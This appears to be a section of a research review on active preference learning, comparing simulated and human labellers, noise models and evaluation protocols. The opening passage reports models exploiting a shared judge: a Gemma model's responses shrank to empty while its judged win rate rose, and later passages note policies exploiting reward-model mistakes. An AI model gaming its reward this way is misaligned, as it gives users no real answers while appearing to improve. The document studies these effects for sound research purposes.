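### When the labeller also marks the result

In simulated robot tasks, researchers can fairly use the same reward to produce the labels and to test the learner, because they defined the task by that reward. In language-model studies, the reward model or judge only approximates what people want. If the same model both labels and evaluates, a learner that copies the model's mistakes is scored as if it were right.

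Oh and colleagues, for example, trained Gemma-2B with labels from Beaver and checked 16 responses at intervals. The average length fell from 206 characters to 59 after 200 steps, and by step 500 all 16 responses were empty. Meanwhile, the win rate, with Beaver as evaluator, rose from 0.50 to above 0.70. An empty response is harmless, but any human evaluator would have noticed that the model had stopped answering. A Llama model with DeBERTa as judge learned to answer a question about naphthalene with a remark about an election.

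One passage in the paper mentions a separate judge for evaluation, but in the more detailed account of the experiments, each judge evaluates the models it provided labels for.

Shared errors can distort the active gain as well as the scores. Suppose a judge and a group of people disagree on 20% of pairs. A reward model trained on random questions reproduces the judge's choice on 80% of pairs, and one trained on active questions does so on 90%. Measured by the judge, the active gain is 10 points. The gain measured by people depends on where the additional matches fall:

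| Where the additional matches with the judge fall | Gain measured by the judge | Gain measured by people |
|---|---|---|
| Only on pairs where people agree with the judge | +10 points | +10 points |
| Spread evenly over all pairs | +10 points | +6 points |
| Only on pairs where people disagree with the judge | +10 points | −10 points |

The judge's own evaluation can't distinguish these cases. A method that learns the judge's preferences faster is better at learning human preferences only if the judge is right about the pairs that give the method its advantage.

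A second measure can change which method looks better. Oh and colleagues also tested their models on seven standard benchmarks with fixed correct answers. When GPT-5-mini judged responses to the harmlessness prompts, random selection had the higher win rate for all three models, but active selection scored 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points higher on the benchmarks for all three. The benchmarks measure general ability rather than harmlessness, so they don't show which method people would prefer, but they do show that the gain from active selection in this experiment depends on who or what does the marking. Melikidze and colleagues partly avoid this problem because their evaluation includes tests such as GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems whose answers don't depend on the annotator's opinion.

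### Stored human answers

A stored dataset brings back real human mistakes and disagreements. Zhou and Biyik used one for their test with crowd labels on control tasks.

Zhao and Jun did the same with the Anthropic dataset and a learner that takes embeddings from a small Gemma 2 model and fits one weight to each feature. The learner uses the Bradley-Terry formula, but the stored answers came from people rather than from that formula.

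Their acquisition function targets pairs whose winner is still in doubt. For each pair, the learner has an estimate of the reward gap and a margin of error around it, and the score is

remaining uncertainty = margin of error − size of the estimated gap

Suppose one pair has an estimated gap of 2 with a margin of 1.5, and another has a gap of 0.2 with a margin of 0.6. The first pair scores −0.5 because all its plausible gaps lie on one side of zero. The second scores 0.4, so the learner selects it for labeling, even though its margin is smaller. On the Anthropic data, the learner predicted held-out answers more accurately with this rule than with random selection or four other active methods, on average over 50 runs.

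The learner queried pairs in batches of 50, and each pair had one fixed answer. The 50 runs differ only in how the researchers split the data into training and test sets, so if the recorded answers happened to favour one method, they would tend to favour it in every run. Close agreement between the runs therefore doesn't show that the result would hold if the same people answered again.

Zhao and Jun's guarantees also assume that the learner can ask about the same pair repeatedly and get an independent answer each time, which a stored dataset with one answer per pair doesn't allow. A separate test with synthetic data met this condition, using up to 20,000 labels for 100 pairs, or an average of up to 200 per pair. On the 40 hardest pairs, the reward gap was between about 0.045 and 0.09, so a labeller who follows the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 1 picks the better option only 51% to 52% of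 the time. A simulated labeller can answer such a question hundreds of times independently, but a person would remember the previous answer.

On the synthetic data, the researchers tested a second algorithm, which plans its queries in rounds instead of picking the pairs with the highest remaining uncertainty. It could confidently identify the winner in a larger share of pairs than any of its five rivals. Uncertainty sampling, which amounts to entropy-based selection with this learner, did significantly worse than the other methods, including random selection. It kept choosing the hard pairs, which were similar to one another, and so learned little about the rest. On the human answers, uncertainty sampling started slowly but eventually came close to the remaining-uncertainty rule. The difference between the synthetic and human results is little evidence about labellers, because the researchers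 built the synthetic pool with a cluster of similar hard pairs.

Replay can also leak answers to the learner. Zhao and Jun stored each pair as the chosen response minus the rejected one, so the correct prediction was always positive. One of the rival methods picked pairs whose predicted gap might be below 0.1. It could therefore favour pairs that the model was getting wrong, which a learner could not identify before a live person had answered. The remaining-uncertainty rule uses the size of the gap but not its sign, so it did not have this advantage. Replay also treats the recorded choice as correct, even when the person made a mistake.

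The same mistakes in the test set shrink the measured gain. If a share e of the test labels is wrong at random, a model that is right with probability a will match the labels with probability e + a(1 − 2e). The measured difference in accuracy between active and random selection is therefore the real difference multiplied by 1 − 2e. With a quarter of the labels wrong, a real gain of 10 points appears as 5. When a golden reward model supplies the test labels, they are correct by definition, so the test shows the full difference. If the gain is smaller with stored human answers than with a golden model, the cause could therefore be errors in the test labels rather than the questions the learner chose.

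In a later version of the paper, the researchers added a test in which reward models judged the responses. A Qwen model wrote eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and each learned reward model picked one. Two other reward models, both built on Llama, scored the picks. The roles were well separated, since human answers trained the learner and the judges had no part in the labelling. The results favoured the remaining-uncertainty rule over all five rivals at three labelling budgets, although some confidence intervals included zero. The paper reports each improvement as a percentage of the rival's gain over a random pick. For example, if a random pick scores 10 on average, a rival's pick 12 and the remaining-uncertainty rule's pick 12.2, the improvement is 10%, because the extra 0.2 is 10% of the rival's gain of 2.

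A stored dataset may also contain no human answers. The original version of the paper reports results on three widely used preference datasets, described in its abstract as real-world: the Anthropic data, Nectar, and a cleaned version of UltraFeedback. According to Melikidze and colleagues, language models scored or ranked the responses in UltraFeedback and Nectar, so on those two datasets the learner was recovering a model's judgments. The new method beat all its rivals on UltraFeedback, but uncertainty sampling caught up with it on Nectar. The method therefore had an advantage with both human and machine labels, but the sizes of the gains aren't comparable because the datasets also differ in their prompts and responses.

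### Human and machine labels in one experiment

To isolate the labeller's effect, a study must run active and random selection on the same items with both human and simulated labels. No study seems to have done this for comparisons between language-model responses. In the closest one, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to recognise hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. Crowd workers and two language models, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5, labelled the same comments by answering the same two questions: whether a comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrays these groups negatively.

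The active learner could choose from 3,800 comments, each with one stored human label. It started with 30 labels and added 50 in each of ten rounds, for a total of 530. The researchers tried four acquisition functions and four types of classifier, with ten runs each. They scored every classifier on separate comments against the majority view of several people, regardless of which source had supplied the training labels.

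No acquisition function reliably beat random selection with either human or machine labels. The gain from active learning was about the same in both cases only because it was close to zero, so the experiment can't show whether machine labels would preserve a gain that exists with human labels. The pool may also have left little room to improve on random selection. A language model had already removed comments on other subjects, and the researchers had used GPT-5.2's labels to raise the share of hostile comments to about 40%. Even when people supplied the training labels, random selection therefore drew from a pool that a machine annotator had helped to enrich.

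The study shows clearly how machine errors differ from random mistakes. When GPT-5.2 answered a single overall question instead of two, it marked 30.2% of the wider pool of about 26,000 comments as hostile, up from 21.8%. Only GPT-5.2 with two questions made false positives and false negatives in about the same proportion as people. The other versions flagged too many comments about border control and economic competition. Because these errors depend on the topic, an active learner that concentrates on one of those topics could collect many of them.

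Researchers could compare simulated and human annotators on pairwise preferences using existing data. They could run active and random selection on the Anthropic pairs twice, once with the stored human answers and once with a golden reward model's choices, and score all four results against the same held-out human answers.

The choice of labeller also changes how much money active selection can save. Hakimi and colleagues paid about 8.3 cents for each human label and 0.1 cents for each label from GPT-5.2. If active selection needed only half of the 530 labels, it would save $22 with people and 29 cents with the language model. But active selection took longer in the experiments by Oh and colleagues, where a cycle of selection and training lasted 181 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for random selection.

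## How can simulated raters be made more realistic, and how can that be checked?

The active gain depends on which questions a simulated rater gets wrong, but the errors of B-Pref's teachers either depend only on the rewards in the two clips or are equally likely on every question. Researchers still use these teachers. For example, *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts them to feedback on single clips. Its version of Skip drops labels at random, whereas the original dropped pairs in which both clips were poor. Newer proposals make errors depend on what the options look like, how far they are from what the person wants, or who is answering. Others take the errors from human data.

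### Errors that depend on what a clip shows

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) makes a modest change to the simulated rater by adding random noise to the rewards before the rater compares them. The rater therefore makes mistakes mainly on pairs with similar rewards. A Bradley-Terry labeller does the same, so the usual learner's model of the rater is still nearly correct. The researchers call for studies with people to set the amount of noise.

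*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* goes further. Its simulated teacher starts from an oracle's answer and reverses it with a probability N that depends on the two clips:

P(A over B) = T(A over B) × (1 − N) + T(B over A) × N

Here T is the oracle's probability of choosing the first clip over the second. If N is constant, this is B-Pref's Mistake teacher. The paper's alternatives are:

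| Noise | Which answers the program reverses |
|---|---|
| Similarity | N = min(1, 1/d²), where d is the distance between the two clips |
| Magnitude | N = 1/(1 + exp(−β log(1+\|Δ\|) sign(Δ))), where Δ is the difference in the average size of chosen features, such as joint torques |
| Margin | All answers on the pairs with the smallest reward gaps, as predicted by the learner's own reward model |
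| Hybrid | Answers on the pairs with the highest α × (similarity or magnitude score) + (1 − α) × (margin score) |

The idea behind similarity noise is plausible, but the formula makes errors too likely when clips are similar. At a distance of 1 or less, N is 1, so the teacher always picks the worse clip. A person who can't tell two clips apart would guess and be right half the time, so N should not exceed 0.5. The magnitude formula gives different results depending on the order of the clips, although the paper assumes that order doesn't matter. With β = 1 and torques that differ by 3, the chance of an error is 80% in one order and 20% in the other.

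Margin noise is awkward for testing active selection because it depends on the learner instead of the person. An entropy-based learner selects the pairs for which it predicts the smallest gap. Suppose the program reverses answers on the closest 10% of a pool of 1,000 pairs, and the learner selects 100 for labeling. Random selection would collect about ten wrong labels, while entropy-based selection would collect 100. If the program instead reverses answers on the closest 10% of the pairs already selected, both methods collect ten. The gain from active selection would therefore depend on a programming detail unrelated to people.

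The researchers tested these types of noise on three simulated running and walking robots and three robot-arm tasks, with 10% to 40% of labels reversed. Their main learner was RIME, which is designed to tolerate label errors that are equally likely on every pair. RIME keeps labels that fit its current reward model and discards or reverses those that strongly contradict it. When the model predicts a preference with 95% certainty, a wrong label has a penalty of 3.0 and is easy to detect. When the prediction is 50-50, the penalty is 0.69 whether the label is right or wrong, so RIME misses errors on close pairs.

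The table shows the average return of agents trained with RIME, for some of the noises.

| Noise | Walker, 10% | HalfCheetah, 10% | Quadruped, 10% | HalfCheetah, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 848 | 652 | 575 | 309 |
| Magnitude | 905 | 642 | 568 | 114 |
| Similarity | 777 | 585 | 443 | 270 |
| Margin | 918 | 550 | 460 | 2 |
| Similarity and margin | 762 | 562 | 326 | 0 |

At 10%, the agents did worse than with uniform noise in 20 of the 24 comparisons on these three robots. The collapse on HalfCheetah at 40% is clear, but most individual differences are uncertain because each figure averages only five runs. The gap of 249 on Quadruped, for example, is about 1.7 standard errors.

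RIME also lost its advantage over methods with no protection against noise. At least one of three such methods beat it in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. One of the three, SURF, often did worst, possibly because it uses its own reward model to label extra pairs and so multiplies the teacher's errors. A method's success against uniform flips therefore doesn't reliably predict how it will do against errors with a pattern, and the same may be true of selection rules.

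The paper also used Qwen2.5-VL, a family of models that process images and text, as teachers. On CartPole, a pole-balancing task, the smallest model got 45.8% of the comparisons wrong, yet the agent trained on its labels reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 with uniform flips at the same rate. Most of the model's mistakes were on pairs of similar images, where a wrong label does little harm. The two larger models made far fewer mistakes on CartPole, but their agents did worse than agents trained with uniform flips at the same rate. These results come from single runs.

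No one has compared any of the noise functions with human errors, and the researchers leave user studies to future work. Their experiments compare noise functions and learners but do not compare selection rules.

### Options that are too close or too far apart

Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, argue that people answer unreliably when two options are nearly identical and also when they are so different that there is no common ground for comparing them. Their confidence-aware response model represents what a person wants as a point in a space of options, and the person prefers whichever option is closer to it. If D_A and D_B are the squared distances from that ideal point to A and B, then

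P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−f)), with f = (D_B − D_A) / (σ₀ √(D_A² + D_B²))

In the usual model, f = k(D_B − D_A), so people become ever more reliable as the difference between the two distances grows. The new formula divides this difference by a term that grows with both distances, to reflect the assumption that people judge an option less precisely the further it is from their ideal. The constant σ₀ sets the amount of noise.

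Take a person whose ideal is at 1 on some scale, with k = 1 and σ₀ = 0.3.

| Options | Chance of picking the closer one, usual model | Confidence-aware model |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 and 0.1 | 60% | 71% |
| −1 and 1 | 98% | 97% |
| −10 and 10 | Nearly 100% | 71% |

In the bottom row, both options are far from what the person wants, and the person struggles to say which is worse. But a wide gap doesn't cause errors by itself. If the options are at 1 and 100, the formula again gives 97%, because one of them is exactly what the person wants. The model therefore describes difficulty in ranking bad options better than a lack of common ground.

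The response model affects which questions a learner selects. With the usual model and a constant k, information gain is higher for options that are far apart. With the new model, the best question has options that are a moderate distance apart, differ along the direction of greatest uncertainty, and have their midpoint at the learner's current estimate of the ideal.

Nadagouda and colleagues found that active selection did better than random selection, both with simulated users whose ideal points the researchers drew at random and when the learner had to tune three settings of a wheeled robot's controller. The robot result is more informative about noise. The rater in that test was a program that compared how closely the robot followed its path, and it became steadily more reliable as the difference grew, so its errors apparently didn't follow the formula that the learner assumed.

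For human data, the researchers used the stored answers of three people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. They report that a faster version of their method was about as accurate as a search of the whole pool. That comparison doesn't test whether people answer as the formula predicts, but the same data could be used to do so, since the three people gave 1,874, 1,010 and 837 answers. Researchers could fit both formulas to half of each person's answers and see which better predicts the other half.

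### Simulated crowds for language tasks

The most careful attempt to imitate a group of raters in language tasks is still an early one, *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023). It was designed so that researchers could develop training methods on cheap simulated preferences and have the same methods perform best with human ones. Dubois, Li and colleagues created 13 simulated annotators by varying the language model, the prompt's wording and examples, and the number of questions per request. When generating training labels, they also reversed 25% of the answers at random to imitate people's inconsistency.

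The researchers then checked the simulation against human annotators. Without the random flips, the simulated group agreed with the majority vote of three crowd workers on 65% of pairs, while another person agreed with that vote on 66%. The researchers also measured variability as the average error of one annotation against the majority of three others from the same source. It was 0.35 for people, 0.26 for the simulated group without flips and 0.43 with them, but only 0.10 for GPT-4 with a single prompt.

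That difference in variability affected training. With human labels, a model's win rate rose as training pushed the learned reward higher, then fell as the model began to exploit the reward's mistakes. The simulated group reproduced this fall. The single GPT-4 prompt didn't, although it matched human labels at least as well as the group did, so agreement with human labels isn't enough to show that a simulated rater is realistic. The single prompt also made one method look much better than another, when the other method did better with human labels.

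The headline result is a rank correlation of 0.98 between simulated and human results for 11 systems. These ranged from an untuned model that won 7% of human comparisons to GPT-4 at 70%, and such wide differences are easy to rank. For the six systems that the researchers trained themselves and tested with people, the correlation was 0.94. The win rates show how well the simulation reproduced the size of each gain, in percentage points:

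| Gain over a model fine-tuned on 10,000 examples | Simulated | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with PPO | +10.1 | +10.8 |
| Picking the best of 1,024 responses | +8.3 | +6.4 |
| Fine-tuning on the best responses | +5.2 | +1.4 |
| Fine-tuning on 52,000 examples instead | +2.5 | −3.6 |

The simulation reproduced the large gains well but was unreliable for the small ones, and the sign differed in the bottom row. Each gain has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the sign in that row is uncertain in both columns. But gains from active learning are often this small, and a high rank correlation among very different methods is weak evidence that a simulator can measure them.

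Dubois and colleagues didn't test active selection, and their random flips are poorly suited to testing it. Every pair's label is equally likely to be flipped, and in the constructed example with queries A and B, active selection with uniform flips still looked better than it really was.

*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) cites AlpacaFarm and another paper for an observed disagreement rate of 25% among labellers. In AlpacaFarm, however, 25% is the flip rate the researchers chose, and a person disagreed with the majority on 34% of pairs. A disagreement rate is also different from an error rate. Two raters who share a goal and err independently disagree on 25% of pairs when each is wrong on about 15%.

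#### How closely do newer models follow people?

Language models have improved a great deal since then, and recent evidence on where their judgments differ from people's is partly encouraging. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 language models with human coders across 14 text-classification studies. Models and people agreed much less on texts that the human coders also disagreed about. If the same is true of preferences, a language-model rater would differ from a typical person mostly on questions that people find hard, a pattern that flipping answers at the same rate on every question can't imitate.

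However, a model can agree closely with human raters without varying as they do. For *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), six people classified web documents, and each agreed more with two language models than with the other people. A model can achieve this by always giving the most common answer. Suppose each person gives the majority's answer to 80% of yes-or-no questions, with independent exceptions. Two people then agree on 68% of the questions, while a model that always gives the majority's answer agrees with each of them on 80%. The model agrees more because it lacks the variation that a simulated crowd needs. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement between annotators, warns that language models' judgments understate how much people disagree.

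Simulated raters need to differ from one another consistently, not just answer at random. *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (2025) discusses giving models the backgrounds of particular annotators, and cites earlier work that adjusted the temperature, a setting for how random a model's output is. A higher temperature makes one rater give different answers to the same question. It can reproduce a 60/40 split in the labels, but not a group in which 60% of people always say A and 40% always say B. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) found that differences between annotators depend on the person as well as the item, and it evaluates a simulated annotator by how closely it follows one real annotator's past decisions and explanations. For learners that keep track of who answered, matching individual annotators is a better target than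 matching the overall split.

Small changes to the setup also affect how closely a simulated rater agrees with human raters. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), GPT-5.4 stood in for human annotators and was too generous, with a false positive rate of 43%. Adding one sentence that asked for conservative judgments raised its kappa with the human majority from 0.40 to 0.48. Switching to GPT-5.5 gave a kappa of 0.59, while experts had an average kappa of 0.72 with one another.

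### Noise taken from human answers

Another approach is to base the simulated errors on data. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) simulated people who label words as positive or negative, using a dataset with the mean and variance of each word's sentiment score. For each question, the program draws a score from a normal distribution with that mean and variance and answers "positive" if the score is above zero. A word with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 is labeled positive 69% of the time, but a word with the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.5 is labeled positive 98% of the time. A formula that uses the mean scores and a single β for every word would give both words the same probability of a positive label.

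Active selection still outperformed random selection with these answers. The learner needed about 1,300 labels to reach 75% accuracy when it chose words by estimated information gain, and more than 2,000 when it chose them at random. When the simulated person also picked the most positive or negative of four words, active selection reduced the number of questions from about 700 to 500. The learner's formula only approximated the distribution of the human scores, so these results are evidence that active selection can still help under realistic noise on a simple task.

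The simulated answers still don't come from any particular person, because the program draws a new score for each question, as if a different person answered each time. Drawing scores this way can also create false disagreement when the program compares two items. In a second experiment, on the beauty of landscape photographs, the program drew a score for each photograph from its recorded ratings, independently of the other photograph's score. Suppose a strict rater gives photographs A and B scores of 5 and 4, and a generous one gives them 7 and 6. Both prefer A, but a program that draws the scores independently will pick B a quarter of the time, when it compares the strict rater's 5 for A with the generous rater's 6 for B.

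Martín-Urcelay and colleagues measured how long live participants took to answer. A plain label took 4.4 seconds, choosing from four words 6.5 and ranking four words 17.3. With active selection, reaching 75% accuracy took 1,310 labels, 468 choices or 191 rankings. At those speeds, the labels would take about 95 minutes, the choices 51 and the rankings 55, so choosing was the fastest method even though ranking needed the fewest questions. Adding measured response times to a simulated rater is easy, and it would let researchers compare active and random selection by annotation time as well as by number of labels.

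Most projects don't have thousands of ratings, but they could fit a noise model to a few hundred answers. One such model is

P(A over B) = λ/2 + (1 − λ) / (1 + exp(−β(x) × (R(A) − R(B)))), with log β(x) = b₀ + b₁x

Here λ is the share of answers given without attention, and x is a property of the pair, such as how similar the clips are. If b₁ is zero, reliability depends only on the reward gap. The people in the sample need a goal with a known reward, like the target scores that volunteers wrote down in the golf study.

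The choice of calibration questions matters more than their number. If only 2% of random pairs are the kind that active selection tends to pick, 200 random questions will include about four of them, too few to show whether people find them hard. Researchers should therefore let the active learner choose about half of the calibration questions. With 50 answers to such pairs and a true accuracy of 62%, the standard error is 7 points, small enough to rule out an accuracy of 92% but not 70%. Asking some questions twice would show whether people's errors are random or consistent. The published studies of active reward learning described so far fitted at most one β.

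None of these proposals has had both kinds of test that matter here.

| Proposal | Compared with people | Active selection compared with random |
|---|---|---|
| Feature-dependent noise | No | No |
| Confidence-aware model, Nadagouda and colleagues | Formula not tested on people | Yes, with simulated answers |
| Simulated crowd, Dubois and colleagues | Labels, variability and method rankings | No |
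| Noise from ratings, Martín-Urcelay and colleagues | Errors drawn from human ratings | Yes, with simulated answers |

### What a check should measure

Most checks of simulated raters measure how often their labels match people's, but that isn't enough. Metcalf and colleagues found that policies trained on human and simulated labels could perform almost equally well even when the labels agreed on only 58% of pairs. In active learning, a simulator can also match people's overall accuracy exactly and still differ from them on the pairs the learner selects.

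A useful first check is to compare human and simulated accuracy separately on random and actively chosen questions, because raters with the same overall accuracy can differ on the questions an active learner selects. Suppose people are right on 60% of one kind of pair and on 90% of the rest. If that kind makes up 10% of the pool, their overall accuracy is 87%. A simulated rater with a 13% chance of error on every pair matches them when pairs are selected at random. If the active learner selects only the harder kind, the simulated rater is still right 87% of the time, but people are right only 60% of the time. An answer that is right 87% of the time carries 0.44 bits of information about which option is better, and one that is right 60% of the time carries 0.03.

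Agreement can also rise because people and the model make the same mistakes. *AltRA-Test* (2026) takes this into account. It proposes a test of whether a language model can replace human annotators who have each labelled different items, and examines that test by simulating annotators with personal biases and also a case in which people and the model are drawn to the same wrong answer.

A simulator meant for comparing selection rules should reproduce the sign and size of the active gain found with people. An equal error in both arms cancels out, but a 10-point error in the active arm alone makes the gain wrong by 10 points.

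### A workable protocol

The golf task is a good place to start because researchers can use each volunteer's written scores to build a simulated counterpart. The study needs two separate groups of people. The first, perhaps 20 people, answers calibration questions, and the researchers fit noise models to those answers. They then simulate the whole experiment and publish the active gain they predict for the second group, with a margin of error, before anyone in that group answers a question.

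The second group supplies the data for the two human cells, and the simulated counterparts supply the data for the other two. Each person answers 50 questions in shuffled order: 15 chosen by the active rule, 15 chosen at random and 20 for testing. This is no more questions than in the original study.

The unit of analysis is then one number per person, the accuracy of the active learner minus that of the random one. If these gains vary between people with a standard deviation of 0.2, 60 people give an average with a 95% margin of about 0.05 either way. Together they would answer 3,000 questions, which would take three to four hours in total at the pace of Christiano and colleagues' contractors, not counting the time the learner needs to choose each question.

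Answers from the same person resemble one another, so the test answers should not be treated as independent. With m answers per person and a correlation of ρ between them, the variance of the average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if the answers were independent. For 20 answers and a correlation of 0.1, this factor is 2.9, so the 1,200 test answers are equivalent to about 410 independent ones. When a learner pools labels from several people, the unit of analysis is the training run together with the people who labelled for it. Twelve groups of five people then give 12 observations, however many questions they answer.

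Researchers should compare the fitted model's prediction with simpler ones. If a matched labeller predicts a gain of 0.20, the fitted model predicts 0.11, and the measured gain with people is 0.12 ± 0.05, the fitted model has passed and the matched labeller has failed. If the measured gain is 0.15 ± 0.10, the study was too small to distinguish between them. A result on one task with one acquisition function could also be luck, so it would be worth testing a second acquisition function, which adds 15 questions per person. A simulator deserves more trust if it correctly predicts a large gain for one function and none for the other.

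Later studies that can't afford human participants should at least report the active gain under several kinds of noise. Changing only the amount of noise, as *Residual Reward Models* does by flipping 10% and 15% of labels uniformly, is less useful. A better range would include a matched labeller, uniform flips, similarity noise capped at the error rate of guessing, the confidence-aware model, a labeller that judges by regret and the model fitted to people. If the active gain is positive under all of them, the choice of noise model hardly matters. If it is positive under some and negative under others, a few hundred human answers to the pairs on which those models disagree would show which models fit people better.

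### More settings to tune

A more detailed simulator gives researchers more ways to favour their own method, deliberately or not. Suppose a selection rule has no real advantage, and someone runs an independent test of it under each of 20 noise settings. The chance that at least one test is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A paper that reported only a setting with a significant result would make the rule look effective.

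Feature-dependent noise shows how much freedom researchers can have in choosing a simulated rater's settings. For the hybrid of magnitude and margin noise, *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* varies α by robot and noise level. On HalfCheetah, α is 0.9 when 10% of labels are wrong, 0.3 at 20% and 30%, and 0.1 at 40%. On Walker, it rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If the researchers chose these values after seeing which ones hurt RIME most, the hybrid would look harder than a typical pattern of human error. Language-model raters have even more settings, since the prompt, model version and temperature can all change the labels.

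The remedy is to fix the simulator's settings before comparing selection rules. Researchers would publish the noise formulas, fitted values, prompts and model versions, use the same ones for the active and random arms, and report every result. Ideally, someone other than the developers of the tested methods would maintain the simulator. Simple simulators need the same precautions because they have settings too. Zhou and Biyik had to choose a β for their labeller and an expected noise level for their learner, and performance was sensitive to the expected noise level.

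Fixing the settings prevents tuning, but it doesn't make them accurate. If every laboratory adopted the same wrong noise model, their results would agree but still mispredict what happens with people. The values therefore have to come from a calibration group, and researchers need to repeat the human part of the test when they move to a new kind of task or a new population of raters.
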